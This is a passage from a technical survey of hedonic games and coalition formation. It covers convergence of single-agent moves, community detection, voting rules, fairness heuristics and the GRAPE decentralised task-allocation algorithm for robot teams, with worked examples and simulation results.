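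The usual remedy is to run the loop many times, with different orders or starting points, and keep the best result. If the program picks the first mover at random in this example, it reaches 12 a third of the time, and the probability that ten runs all miss it is about 1.7%. If a run takes two seconds, 150 runs fit into five minutes, or more on several processors. In a large game, the chance of finding the best partition in one run is unknown and may be tiny, so restarts improve the result but don't guarantee its quality.

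Always making the move with the largest gain can take more moves than another order. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (Felipe, Avrachenkov and Menasché, 2025) gives an example in which three people, P, Q and R, are mutual friends, and S is friends only with P. Each person gets 0.9 for every friend in their group and −0.1 for every stranger. At the start P and S are together and the other two are alone. If the loop always takes the largest gain, Q joins R (0.9), P leaves S to join them (0.9) and S follows (0.7), which makes three moves. If Q instead joins P and S for a gain of 0.8, R follows for a gain of 1.7, and all four are together after two moves. In other networks the greedy order is faster.

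### When the loop runs forever

In symmetric additively separable games, the potential function guarantees that the loop ends. Without symmetry, it may never end, as with Alice and Bob or the five agents in the ring. In the large random games that Bullinger and Kraiczy studied, a Nash stable partition almost never exists, so the loop almost never ends.

Zech and Bullinger (2025) prove in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* that it is hard to predict whether moves from a given starting partition will reach a stable one. Deciding whether some sequence of moves does so is NP-hard, and deciding whether every sequence ends is coNP-hard. Both results hold for additively separable, fractional and modified fractional games, under Nash stability, individual stability, contractual Nash stability and rules that put each move to a vote. The only exception among these rules is contractual individual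 stability, which lets members of both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins veto the move.

Their proof uses a single game that cycles to show that the question is hard for a whole class of games. Like the proof about checking Pareto optimality, it starts from exact cover. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the available sets are {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, the first and last sets form an exact cover.

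- Each element and each set becomes an agent. There are also two captains, since an exact cover of six elements needs two sets.
- Element agents can join either captain. A set agent can join a captain only if the captain's team consists of exactly that set's three elements. After that, nobody on the team moves again.
- If the agents for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} both find a team, another agent leaves its partner to join the group that the set agents came from. The partner is now alone and free to move.
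- If the agent for {2,3,4} finds a team first, the elements 1, 5 and 6 are left over. No other set agent can follow, and the partner stays where it is.

The partner's next move leads into a game that cycles. In the proof about whether some sequence of moves ends, agents freed in this way let the cycling agents settle, while in the proof about whether every sequence ends, the freed agent starts the cycle. In both proofs, predicting whether the loop ends requires solving exact cover.

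A program therefore needs a limit on the number of moves. When it reaches the limit, it can return the best partition it has seen and quickly check whether that partition is stable.

With a double veto the loop always ends, as an earlier section showed. If it starts with everyone alone, nobody ever falls below 0. Other starting points can leave agents trapped, such as b and c in {a,b,c}, {d}. Zech and Bullinger prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether double-veto moves from a given partition can lead to an individually rational one, even if every value is 1 or −1.

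Starting with everyone alone also guarantees a short route to any final partition that the loop can reach from there. The number of moves is n minus the number of coalitions, or 950 for 1,000 agents in 50 coalitions. In each final coalition, exactly one agent has never moved. All the others can go straight to that agent, in the order of their last moves in the original run. However, this order comes from the original run, which can be exponentially long.

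Long sequences of moves occur only when some agents like others who are indifferent to them. When an agent joins a coalition because it likes a member, that member will veto its departure if the liking is mutual, and may veto its arrival if it dislikes the agent. Only an indifferent member lets the agent come and go freely. In a game with n agents, s of whom like somebody who is indifferent to them, Zech and Bullinger can order the moves so that at most sˢ + n are needed. For 1,000 agents, this bound is 4,125 moves when s is 5, but about ten billion when s is 10. Nobody knows whether a fast method exists for every game.

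### Finding communities in networks

Single-agent moves have been used heavily for years outside game theory, for example in *community detection*, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Two standard methods, Louvain and its successor Leiden, work on very large networks by moving one node at a time to whichever community raises a score the most. They then merge each community into a single node and repeat the process, so later moves shift whole groups.

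Felipe and colleagues show that with one widely used score, the *constant Potts model*, these moves are the single-agent moves of a symmetric additively separable game. A linked node, or friend, is worth 1 − γ and an unlinked node, or stranger, is worth −γ. An agent with d friends in a community of m other members therefore has the utility

d − γm.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *resolution*. An agent on its own gains by joining a community if more than a fraction γ of the community's members are its friends. At γ = 0, strangers do no harm and the best partition is one big group. At γ = 1, friends add no value, so no group is better than being alone. With n agents, the friends-and-enemies games from an earlier section correspond to γ = 1/(n + 1) for friend-seeking preferences and γ = n/(n + 1) for enemy-averse ones.

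Most choices in between involve a trade-off. Suppose an agent can join a community where 8 of 20 members are friends or one where 12 of 60 are. The larger one has 4 more friends and 40 more members, so the agent prefers it if γ is below 4/40 = 0.1 and the smaller one if γ is above 0.1.

The formula uses only the number of friends an agent has in each community and the community's size, so each check is fast even though every agent in this game has a nonzero value for every other. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten friends each, the program reads ten links instead of 999 values.

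*Modularity*, an older score, also gives a symmetric additively separable game, but its penalty for a pair depends on the whole network. It is the product of the two nodes' link counts divided by twice the total number of links. For two nodes with 20 links each, the penalty is 0.1 in a network with 2,000 links and 0.001 in one with 200,000. Small groups that would stay apart in a small network can therefore merge in a large one. Using a constant penalty γ for every pair avoids this.

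Felipe and colleagues prove that the loop ends if γ is a fraction b/c, whatever the order of moves. Every gain is then a multiple of 1/c, so each move raises the potential by at least 1/c. The potential always lies between −n² and n², so there are at most 2cn² moves, or 40 million for 1,000 agents and γ = 1/20. This bound is very loose. In their experiments, γ is the share of all possible links that exist, which for 1,020 nodes can have a denominator as large as 519,690. The bound is then about a trillion moves, but the runs finished almost at once.

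These experiments used artificial networks of 1,020 nodes in two to six equal communities. Each pair within a community was linked with a probability between 1% and 10%, and pairs in different communities were linked less often. Each run started from the true partition with between 10% and 100% of the nodes shuffled, as if the network had changed since it was last divided. Felipe and colleagues compared the full Leiden method, its single-node moves alone, one pass through the nodes, *spectral clustering* (a method based on matrix algebra that ignores the starting partition), and leaving the partition unchanged.

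Single-node moves were faster than full Leiden, and their running time hardly changed with the number of communities. Both methods were accurate when at least half of the nodes had been shuffled. With fewer shuffled nodes, leaving the partition alone or making one pass often came closer to the true communities than running the loop to the end. The loop's stable partition may not be the true one, so optimising a nearly correct partition can make it less accurate. Spectral clustering was the most accurate method for two communities, but it fell behind the others as the number of communities grew.

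The paper also suggests choosing between stable partitions by their share of *robust* nodes. A node is robust if it would have no more friends and no fewer strangers in any other community, so it would not move at any γ. For example, if two triangles of friends are joined by a single link and at most two groups are allowed, the partition into triangles is stable at every γ. A single group of all six is stable only up to γ = 0.4, because above that a node with two friends, whose utility is 2 − 5γ, would do better alone. In the experiments, the true communities tended to have a high share of robust nodes. But they were all the same size, which favours this measure. Felipe and colleagues prove that equally large communities that are stable at γ = 0 are stable at every γ.

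### Putting each move to a vote

Another way to make the loop end is to take the other agents' preferences into account. In *Clustering via Hedonic Games* (Csáji, Gundert and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), every agent regards each other agent as a friend, an enemy or neutral. Under the paper's LocPop rule, an agent moves if more agents gain than lose, counting the mover. The LocStab rule also requires the mover to gain.

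To see why voting helps, let an agent's *balance* be the number of friends minus the number of enemies it has in its coalition. When someone joins or leaves, each member's balance changes by 1, 0 or −1, and the member votes by that amount. The total balance of everyone except the mover therefore changes by the sum of the votes. If friendship and enmity are mutual, the mover's balance changes by the same amount.

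For agents that weigh friends and enemies equally, each permitted move then raises the total balance by at least 2. With 1,000 agents who have at most ten friends and ten enemies each, the total lies between −10,000 and 10,000, so the loop ends after at most 10,000 moves. Friend-seeking and enemy-averse agents also reach a stable partition in a polynomial number of moves.

If relations are not mutual, LocStab still ends for agents that weigh friends and enemies equally. Each move raises the mover's balance by at least 1 and cannot lower the others' total, because their net vote is never negative. The same voting rule can trap an agent in a group she wants to leave. If Bob wants to join Alice, the vote is one for and one against, so he stays away. But if they start together, Alice's wish to leave also ends in a tie, so she has to stay. For friend-seeking and enemy-averse agents with one-sided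 relations, the loop can cycle, and deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete.

LocStab runs faster when agents have many neutral relations, because its running time grows as nΔ² log n, where Δ is the largest number of friends or enemies that any agent has. Ignoring constant factors, this is about a million steps for 1,000 agents with Δ = 10 and about 2.5 billion with Δ = 500.

Csáji and colleagues tested both rules on clustering problems by treating nearby data points as friends and distant ones as enemies:

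| Dataset | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Karate club | members of a club and their social ties | 34 |
| Jazz | musicians linked by shared bands | 198 |
| Random-25 | artificial network with 25 communities | 250 |
| Cora | machine learning papers linked by citations | 2,708 |
| Iris | flowers of three species | 150 |
| Breast cancer | diagnostic measurements | 569 |
| Moons | artificial points in two half-moons | 300 |
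| 3-Circles | artificial points in three circles | 300 |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the Python programs took seconds on every dataset except Cora, which took three to five minutes, probably because its agents had many friends and enemies. The programs therefore only just met the five-minute limit on Cora, even though it has fewer than 3,000 agents.

The tests started from three kinds of partition: everyone alone, a random division into the expected number of groups, and the output of a standard method. The main measure was the *Rand index*, the share of all pairs of agents that a partition correctly puts together or keeps apart. LocPop scored about 50% higher than Louvain and Leiden on the karate club and about 10% higher on Random-25. On the clustering datasets, it mostly beat DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, and matched or beat k-means, which groups points around centres.

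These comparisons have weaknesses. The karate club has only 34 members. In Random-25, 96% of all pairs belong to different communities, so putting every agent in its own group would score 0.96, and any method that makes small groups scores well. (The tests by Felipe and colleagues used an adjusted index that corrects for chance.) The results also depended strongly on the distances that defined friends and enemies, while k-means and DBSCAN ran with their initial settings.

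### Raising the worst-off agent

The loop can pursue goals other than stability if the program decides which moves to accept. In *On Maximizing Egalitarian Value in K-coalitional Hedonic Games*, Waxman, Kraus and Hazon (2020) divide pupils into a fixed number of classes of similar size, based on the friends they name. The goal is to make the worst-off pupil as well off as possible and then to keep total welfare high.

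They try two heuristics. *Simulated annealing* moves or swaps random pupils and sometimes accepts a worse partition, to escape partitions that no single move improves. Its score is n times the lowest utility, minus the number of pupils who have that utility. *LexiClimb* accepts only improvements. It picks two classes at random and makes the move that most reduces the number of pupils at the lowest utility, using the next level up to break ties. After several tries without improvement, it restarts from a different partition.

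The starting partition mattered more than the choice of heuristic. In one school, 127 pupils each named three friends, making 381 choices in all. The table compares random starts with starts from KaHIP, a program that divides networks to keep as many links as possible inside the groups.

| Method | Starting partition | Fewest friends for any pupil | Choices satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaHIP alone | | 0 | 320 |
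| Annealing | random | 1 | 210 |
| Annealing | KaHIP | 1 | 303 |
| LexiClimb | random | 1 | 235 |
| LexiClimb | KaHIP | 1 | 319 |

Giving every pupil at least one friend reduced the number of satisfied choices by one. In a second school, 146 pupils ranked up to five friends, with the first choice worth 5 points and the last worth 1. LexiClimb raised the lowest score from 0 to 4 and reduced the total by only 2–3%. On artificial networks, annealing was slightly better for the worst-off agent in small groups, but fell behind as the groups grew.

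The welfare lost to fairness is not always this small. Waxman and colleagues construct a case where agents stand in a circle, each likes the next k agents, and they must be split into k groups. With 1,000 agents and k = 10, the only way to give everyone a friend is to put every tenth agent in the same group, for a total welfare of 1,000. Cutting the circle into ten equal arcs gives 9,450 but leaves the last agent in each arc without a friend.

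### Simulations and the search for the core

Some heuristics also let groups break away. *Multi-Agent Simulation Framework for Large-Scale Coalition Formation* (Janovsky and DeLoach, 2016) simulates thousands of agents that repeatedly leave and join coalitions to raise total value. In the version used for later tests, agents act in random order and each takes the best coalition available. When no agent can improve, they all make a random jump and the search continues.

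Their follow-up, *Forming Stable Coalitions in Large Systems with Self-Interested Agents* (2016), adds two steps. After each round, agents from the same coalition may leave together if none of them loses and at least one gains. An agent builds such a group by adding partners in order of increasing profit instead of trying every possible group. At the end, the program picks, from all the partitions it has visited, one that scores well on both value and stability.

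The tests used 20 to 5,000 agents in two settings: households that buy electricity together and countries that trade surplus goods. A coalition counted as stable if no group of up to four members would break away. On average, 39% of coalitions were stable without the two extra steps and 82% with both. The average gain over being alone was about 6% higher without the extra steps. *Increasing Coalition Stability in Large-Scale Coalition Formation with Self-Interested Agents* (2016), a shorter paper on the electricity setting, reports a rise in stable coalitions from 55% to 84%, with a loss of about 3%.

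The measured stability is an upper estimate, since larger groups might still want to leave. The game is also not strictly hedonic, because an agent's profit is the value it added when it joined. The same members can therefore earn different amounts if they arrive in a different order. The steps that raise value can undo the steps that raise stability, so the combined process may never converge. With more than 100 agents, Janovsky and DeLoach stopped it after ten rounds.

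Vernon-Bido and Collins (2021), in *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games Using Agent-Based Modeling*, measured how often such a search finds a core stable partition. They used a *glove game*, where each agent has some left and right gloves and the members of a coalition split the value of its complete pairs equally. Their program randomly tries six kinds of change: merging two coalitions, removing an agent, forming a pair, moving an agent to another coalition, splitting a coalition, and letting an agent return to being alone.

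The algorithm was tested on ten generated games of each size from three to nine agents, with 50 runs of 100,000 steps per game, and its results were compared with a complete search. Of the 3,500 runs, 3,363 (96%) ended in a core stable partition, compared with 69% for an earlier algorithm. Of the 137 failures, 122 were in games with eight agents. In the one failed game examined, three agents would all have gained by forming a coalition, but each was in a different coalition, and none of the algorithm's routines brings together agents from more than two coalitions at once.

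In games this small, a direct method does better. Because all members of a coalition get the same amount, a program can form the coalition with the highest payoff per member, set it aside and repeat with the remaining agents. The result is always core stable, because in any group that might break away, the first member to be set aside already gets at least as much as that group could offer. Nine agents can form only 511 coalitions, but 40 can form about a trillion. At that size a random search becomes attractive, but nobody can check its result against the full list of core stable partitions.

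## GRAPE: letting each agent choose its own task

The loop in the previous section runs on one computer that knows every agent's utilities and the whole partition. Many missions cannot count on such a computer. In *MATE-BT*, Lee, Gi and colleagues (2026) write software for robot teams that put out fires and rescue victims. They want the robots to make decisions on board because robots break down and can lose contact with mission control. In *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*, Saad, Han and colleagues (2010) study drones and mobile base stations that collect data from sensors. They point out that a command centre running many areas has a heavy load, and that its failure or misuse harms all of them. The sensors may also belong to different owners, who are unlikely to accept a grouping imposed by someone else.

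Hedonic games suit this situation because each agent can work out its own best move. But several agents may move at the same moment, and then they disagree about what the partition is.

### The switch rule

In Saad and colleagues' game, both the agents and the tasks are players. Each task is a device with data waiting to be sent. The agents in a coalition visit its tasks in a loop, collect the data and transmit it to a receiver, and some may stand halfway as relays. A coalition's value rises with the data it delivers and falls with the waiting time, and its members split that value equally.

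Under the *switch rule*, a player leaves its coalition to join another, or to be alone, whenever it strictly prefers to, regardless of how this affects the others. This is a single-agent move that the player carries out itself. Saad and colleagues add the condition that an agent never leaves tasks that no other agent is serving. They also have each player keep a *history* of the coalitions it has been in and value them at 0, the lowest payoff in the game, so it never returns to one.

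The history guarantees that switching ends. Every switch puts the mover in a coalition it has never been in, so the resulting partition is new, and there are only finitely many partitions. This gives a very weak limit on the number of switches, since 5 agents and 10 tasks have about 1.4 billion partitions.

The history also weakens the meaning of "stable". Suppose again that there are two agents, Alice and Bob, and that neither can return to an earlier coalition. If they start together, Alice leaves and Bob cannot follow. If they start apart, Bob joins Alice and she cannot go back to being alone. Either way, the moves end while one of them would still gain by moving. Saad and colleagues call their final partitions Nash stable, but this is true only for preferences that include the history.

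In simulations with 5 agents and up to 25 tasks, agents earned at least 30% more on average than under a rule that gives each agent an equal number of neighbouring tasks. With 40 tasks, the advantage disappeared. When 20 tasks moved at 50 km/h, a coalition lasted about 42 seconds before an agent joined or left, so the agents had to keep choosing again. The scheme also assumes that every agent knows the current partition.

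### Agents that avoid crowds

GRAPE, the method of Jang and colleagues, needs neither a history nor complete knowledge. In its setting, n agents choose among a smaller number of tasks and a *void task*, which means doing nothing and gives a utility of 0. Each agent takes at most one task. Its utility uᵢ(j, p) depends on the task j and on the number p of agents doing it, itself included. Agents may value the same task differently, for example because one is closer to it, and each knows only its own utilities. The aim is to maximize welfare. Agents are interchangeable as co-workers, so robots with several skills need the extension in the next section.

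The method requires that, for any given task, an agent never prefers more co-workers to fewer. Jang and colleagues call such preferences *single-peaked at one*, or SPAO, because being alone on the task is best. An agent may still prefer sharing task 1 with three others to having task 2 for itself. The requirement often makes sense for robots that get in each other's way or share a resource, since each robot then achieves less as the team grows, even if the team achieves more. It rules out tasks that are worthless below a minimum number of robots, unless the designer uses the artificial utilities described earlier.

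Jang and colleagues aim for Nash stability because it saves communication. An agent only has to announce that it has moved. Under individual stability, it would first have to ask every member of the coalition it wants to join for permission.

### Why a newcomer causes at most n moves

Suppose that n − 1 agents are in a Nash stable partition, and another agent arrives and joins the task it likes best.

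1. That task now has one member more than before. Only its members can have a reason to leave, because nothing has improved elsewhere for anyone else.
2. If one of them leaves for the task it likes best, the first task returns to its old size and the second has one extra member. Somebody there may now want to leave, and so on.
3. At any moment, therefore, only one task has an extra member, and all the others have their original numbers. If an agent chooses the void task, the chain ends, since nobody minds company there.
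4. An agent that has moved never moves again. When it chose its task, it counted on the extra member being there, namely itself. The task can't become more crowded than that, and no alternative can become less crowded than it was then.

After a new agent enters, each agent moves at most once, so the kth arrival causes at most k moves, including its own. If n agents enter one at a time, each after the others have settled, they make at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves in all. For 1,000 agents this is 500,500. Because the process always ends with every agent settled, a Nash stable partition always exists.

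Economists already knew that a stable outcome exists in *congestion games*, where each player picks a resource and does worse the more others pick it. Milchtaich proved this in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (1996) for players who each have their own payoff function, as agents do in GRAPE.

### The algorithm line by line

In the field, nobody admits robots to the game one at a time. Under GRAPE all the agents run the same program at once. Each stores four things:

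- a *belief* about the partition, which lists every agent's task and at first has everyone on the void task;
- an *update counter*, the number of moves that have gone into that belief, at first 0;
- a *time stamp*, which in spite of its name is a random number between 0 and 1, at first 0;
- a note of whether the agent is satisfied with its place, at first "no".

The agent then repeats these steps:

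1. If it is not satisfied, it works out its utility on each task, counting itself among the members that its belief lists there, and picks the best.
2. If that task is strictly better than its present one, it moves itself there in its belief, adds 1 to the counter and draws a new time stamp.
3. Whether or not it has moved, it notes that it is satisfied.
4. It sends its belief, counter and time stamp to its neighbours and receives theirs.
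5. If a neighbour's counter is higher than its own, or the counters are equal and the neighbour's time stamp is higher, it replaces its own belief, counter and time stamp with the neighbour's and notes that it is no longer satisfied.

Step 5 settles disagreements. When several agents move at once, their counters are equal, so the move with the highest time stamp counts. The other agents undo their moves and choose again, knowing which move counted. No agent has to wait for a signal from a leader.

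The surviving belief is the one with the most updates, which may not be the best partition. Suppose a network splits in two and each half keeps making moves. When the halves reconnect, every agent adopts the belief of the half that made more moves, and the other half loses the moves it made during the split.

The loop has no exit. After they have settled, agents go on exchanging messages, which lets them respond if something changes.

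### Five agents and two tasks

In some of their tests, Jang and colleagues use a *peaked reward*. A task earns its full reward r when exactly k agents work on it, and less with fewer or more. The agents on it share the reward equally, so with p members each gets

(r/k) · e^(1 − p/k).

Suppose five agents choose between two tasks, with zero travel cost. Task 1 has r = 6 and k = 3, and task 2 has r = 2 and k = 2.

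| Agents on the task | Task 1: each gets | Task 1: total | Task 2: each gets | Task 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 5.73 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5.13 | 0.22 | 1.12 |

Suppose every agent can hear every other. In the first round, all five put themselves on task 1, and each believes it is there alone. One of them has the highest time stamp, so the others adopt its belief, in which they are still idle. In the next two rounds, a second agent and then a third join task 1, for utilities of 2.79 and 2.00.

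In the fourth round, the two idle agents both choose task 2, because each would get 1.65 there and 1.43 on task 1. Only one of these moves takes effect. The other agent would now get 1.00 on task 2, so it joins task 1 for 1.43.

No agent can gain by switching now. Switching would reduce a task 1 agent's utility from 1.43 to 1.00, and the task 2 agent's from 1.65 to 1.03. With four agents on task 1 and one on task 2, the total utility is 5.73 + 1.65 = 7.38.

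The highest possible total is 8, with three agents on task 1 and two on task 2. That partition is not stable, because either agent on task 2 would switch to task 1 to raise its utility from 1.00 to 1.43. Restarts can't help, since every stable partition has four agents on task 1 and one on task 2.

Equal shares cause the loss, as in the earlier example with two robots. If each agent got its marginal contribution instead, a fourth agent on task 1 would get 5.73 − 6 = −0.27, while a second agent on task 2 would get 0.35. The agents would then settle with three on task 1 and two on task 2, for the full value of 8. In this example, marginal contributions fall with each extra member, so they meet GRAPE's requirement.

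### When the order of moves matters

The limit of n(n + 1)/2 moves applies when agents enter one at a time, but the program lets them all compete to move. If every agent can hear every other, the program uses the time stamps to pick one at random among those that want to move. Jang and colleagues argue that the limit still holds, but their proof doesn't cover this case. Milchtaich had found that if players in a congestion game take turns in an arbitrary order, each making its best move, they may repeat the same cycle of moves.

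Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, analyse a family of such games. The smallest has three agents and three tasks, A, B and C. Each agent can do two of the tasks:

| Agent | Utility 4 | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | B alone | B shared | A shared |
| 2 | B alone | C alone | C shared | B shared |
| 3 | C alone | A alone | A shared | C shared |

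Agent 1 starts on A and the other two on C. Agent 3 moves to A, then 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 2 to C and 1 to A. Each move raises the mover's utility by 1, but the six moves return the agents to the starting partition. If agent 2 had gone first, it would have moved to B, and all three agents would have had a utility of 4.

If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the agents eventually reach a stable partition, because some short sequence of best moves leads to one from any partition. This takes two moves on average in the three-agent game. In the same kind of ring with 1,000 agents, starting with half on their first-choice task and half on their second, it takes 250,000 moves on average, and about one run in nine takes more than 500,500. Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that the average grows faster than any polynomial in some larger games. Their simulations support this, but they have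 no proof.

The ring causes no problem if every agent starts on the void task, because they all take their favourite tasks and stop. The problem can arise only from another starting partition, such as one left over from before the mission changed. Jang and colleagues extend their proof to arbitrary starting partitions, but their argument holds most agents fixed and frees them to move one by one, which the program doesn't do.

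Agents in GRAPE's own tests cannot cycle, because they share each reward equally and differ only in their travel costs. This gives the tests a potential function. Each task contributes the sum of the shares an agent would get with one member, with two, and so on up to the current number, and everyone's travel costs are subtracted from the total. When an agent moves, this function rises by exactly what the agent gains, so the moves must end whatever order the agents move in. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* gives a potential result for the whole class of games in which players differ only by a constant of their own.

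The potential differs from welfare. For the five agents, the potential is 11.77 at the stable partition and 11.34 at the best one, so the moves lead away from the best partition. A potential rules out cycles but doesn't by itself limit the agents to n(n + 1)/2 moves. A planner with a central computer can stay within that limit for any utilities that meet the requirement by admitting the agents one at a time, as in the proof.

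### Running time and message size

Jang and colleagues call one pass through the loop a *time step*. If all agents can hear each other, one agent moves in each time step until everyone is satisfied. In a sparse network, news of a move travels from neighbour to neighbour, so in some time steps the agents only pass it on. At most d such steps pass between two moves, where d is the network's *diameter*, the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. The total is therefore O(dn²) time steps, as long as the limit on moves holds.

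In each step, an agent compares the tasks and the void task, which is 21 options if there are 20 tasks. A computer does this in almost no time, so the speed depends on the radio. If a step takes a hundredth of a second, the worst case of 500,500 steps takes 83 minutes, far beyond the five-minute limit. The agents in the simulations needed far fewer moves.

Each message must list every agent's task, so its size grows in proportion to the number of agents. With up to 255 tasks, one byte per agent is enough, so a message covering 1,000 agents takes about a kilobyte. An agent with ten neighbours receives ten such messages in every step.

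Designers can limit the traffic by letting each agent contact only some of its neighbours in each step. The method still works if the links used over a period connect all the agents, but information spreads more slowly. If each agent contacts only one neighbour per step, the number of time steps can grow as n³.

### How far a stable partition can be from the best

When the agents have settled, it is possible to calculate a limit on what they have missed. In a stable partition, no agent would gain by joining the task it has in the best partition, so its present utility is at least what it would get there now. That may be less than what it would get in the best partition, where the task may be less crowded. Nobody knows the best partition, so the bound assumes the worst case for each task j:

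λⱼ = the largest value of p · [uᵢ(j, p) − uᵢ(j, present members plus i)], over all agents i and all numbers p.

Here p is the number of agents the best partition might put on the task. If λ is the sum of these values over all tasks and J is the welfare achieved, the best possible welfare is at most J + λ, so the agents have reached at least J/(J + λ) of it.

In the five-agent example, the worst case for task 1 is p = 2. Two agents could have had 2.79 each, while an agent that joins now gets 1.03, and this gap counted for both agents is 3.53. The worst case for task 2 is one agent getting 1.65 instead of 1.00, a gap of 0.65. λ is the sum of the two gaps, 4.18, so the bound is 7.38/(7.38 + 4.18), or about 64% of the optimal value. The partition actually reaches 92%.

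Jang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds before the run. If a coalition's total utility never falls when another member joins, every Nash stable partition has at least 50% of the best welfare. The proof imagines that each agent whose task differs between the stable partition and the best one works on both tasks at once:

- The combined arrangement is worth at least as much as the best partition, because it only adds members to that partition's coalitions.
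- On its stable task, each agent gets at most what it gets now, because it has at least as many co-workers.
- On its other task, each agent gets at most what it would get by joining that task now. By Nash stability, this is no more than its present utility.

The combined arrangement is therefore worth at most twice the stable partition, and so is the best partition.

The guarantee can't be much higher than 50%. Suppose 100 agents can choose among one task worth 100, however many of them do it, and 99 tasks worth 0.99 each. If all the agents share the large task, each gets 1, and none will leave for 0.99. Welfare is 100, but it would be about 198 if one agent did the large task and the others took a small task each.

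The peaked reward violates the condition, because a task's total falls once it has more than k members. The result can be far below 50%. If ten agents have only one task, with r = 100 and k = 1, all ten will join it, because a share of 0.012 is better than nothing. The task then earns 0.12 instead of the 100 it would earn with one agent. The bound calculated after the run is about 0.12%, so the poor result can be detected.

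Travel costs can also violate the condition. If a distant robot joins a task and adds less to the reward than its travel cost, the coalition's total utility falls, even if the reward always grows with the team.

The artificial utilities for tasks with a minimum number of robots also weaken the guarantee. If the stable partition's true welfare is 100 but these utilities make it appear to be 125, the guarantee falls from 50% to 50% × 100/125 = 40%.

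### Results in simulation

Jang and colleagues placed tasks at random in a square kilometre, with the agents in a smaller square inside it, and ran each setting 100 times. They used the peaked reward and a second one that grows with each added agent, but by less each time. With their settings, this second reward is twice as large for a task with three agents as for a task with one, and three times as large with seven. They compared a network in which every agent hears every other with a tree, which has just enough links to connect everyone.

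With 20 tasks and 80 to 320 agents, the number of moves per agent grew linearly with the number of agents. The total therefore grew with the square of n, like the theorem's limit, but stayed far below it. With 160 agents and 5 to 20 tasks, the number of moves fell as tasks were added, because agents with more options conflict less often.

The sparse network slowed the agents down. They made more moves, because those in the middle changed their choices before information from the edges reached them. They also spent three to four time steps per move passing on information. That is still much better than the worst case, since the average diameter of these networks was between 36 and 92.

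In another test, 320 agents with a radio range of 50 metres divided themselves among five tasks. They needed 1,295 to 1,380 moves, compared with a limit of 51,360, plus 20–30% as many time steps to pass news between agents. At a tenth of a second per time step, the whole process would take about three minutes.

Jang and colleagues compared GRAPE with a search through all of the roughly 17 million ways to assign 12 agents to 3 tasks and the void task. GRAPE came close to the best in almost every run. But the peaked rewards in these tests favour it. Each task's desired team size is proportional to its reward, so r/k is practically the same for all tasks. If we ignore travel, an agent then gets the same utility on every task that has its desired number, and the best partition is stable. In the five-agent example, r/k is 2 for one task and 1 for the other, and GRAPE cannot reach the best partition.

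For larger problems, where a complete search is impossible, only the calculated bound is available. It averaged at least 60–70%.

Jang and colleagues also changed the mission after 160 agents had settled on 10 tasks. They removed or added up to half of the agents or up to half of the tasks, and the agents continued from where they were:

| Change | Extra moves needed |
|---|---|
| Agents lost | few, with no clear link to the number lost |
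| Agents added | more, the more of them arrive |
| Tasks lost | many, since all the agents on those tasks need new ones |
| Tasks added | fewer than for tasks lost, since only some agents are attracted to them |

In every case the number of extra moves was of the same order as the number of agents. A later section covers the general theory of arrivals and departures.

In the final test, a new random set of up to 80% of the agents could not compute or communicate in each time step. The agents took more time steps to settle, but the number of moves and the calculated bound stayed the same.

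### Compared with auctions

Lee and colleagues compared GRAPE with three other methods that run on the robots themselves. In *CBAA*, robots bid for one target at a time. In *CBBA*, they bid for a sequence of targets to visit. The *distributed Hungarian method* finds the best way to pair robots with targets. All three are meant for targets that need one robot each, whereas GRAPE can send several robots to the same target.

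In the simulations, five robots had to put out fires, and a fire went out faster when more robots worked on it. The table shows averages over 15 runs, with distance totaled across all five robots.

| Fires | GRAPE: time | Fastest other method | GRAPE: distance | Shortest distance, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, spread out | 104 s | 101 s (CBBA) | 397 m | 243 m (CBBA) |
| 25, in clusters | 106 s | 84 s (CBBA) | 377 m | 157 m (CBBA) |
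| Five batches of five | 227 s | 156 s (Hungarian) | 1,040 m | 351 m (CBBA) |
| 3 large ones | 60 s | 86 s (Hungarian) | 113 m | 45 m (Hungarian) |

GRAPE was about 30% faster on the large fires, where the other methods can keep at most three of the five robots busy. It was slower or no faster on the small ones, and its robots travelled furthest in all four cases because whole coalitions moved from fire to fire. These were simulations with only five robots. When Lee and colleagues tested their software on four real robots, they used CBAA instead of GRAPE. GRAPE plans only each robot's next task, while CBBA plans a route. In the runs with many small fires, some robots using CBBA dealt with neighbouring fires in turn while others waited, which kept the distances short.

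## Scaling to thousands of agents with different skills

GRAPE assumes that any robot on a task could replace any other. This suits a fleet of identical machines, but Diehl and Adams expect missions that mix several kinds. In their urban example, surveillance requires aircraft with long battery life and long-range sensors, while securing a building requires agile quadrotors that can fly around obstacles. Either kind can search outdoors for hazards.

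Auctions could handle mixtures of skills before hedonic games could, but they were too slow. Diehl and Adams (2023), in *The Viability of Domain Constrained Coalition Formation for Robotic Collectives*, surveyed existing algorithms, most built for teams of 2 to 50 robots, and tested three auction and hedonic-game methods. For some mixtures of skills, none of the three was viable. Adams's group then adapted GRAPE, first to robots with different skills and later to collectives of 10,000.

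### Choosing a task and a skill

A *skill* (Diehl and Adams call it a "service") is a high-level behaviour, such as keeping watch or searching. The person in charge can therefore request "three robots to search" without knowing which sensors that takes. Each robot has a list of skills, and each task has a certain number of *places* to fill for each skill. A robot fills one place at a time, and the mission earns a task's value only if all the task's places are filled.

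When there are too few robots for all the tasks, choosing which tasks to give up makes the problem very hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the best for m tasks, for any fixed ε > 0.

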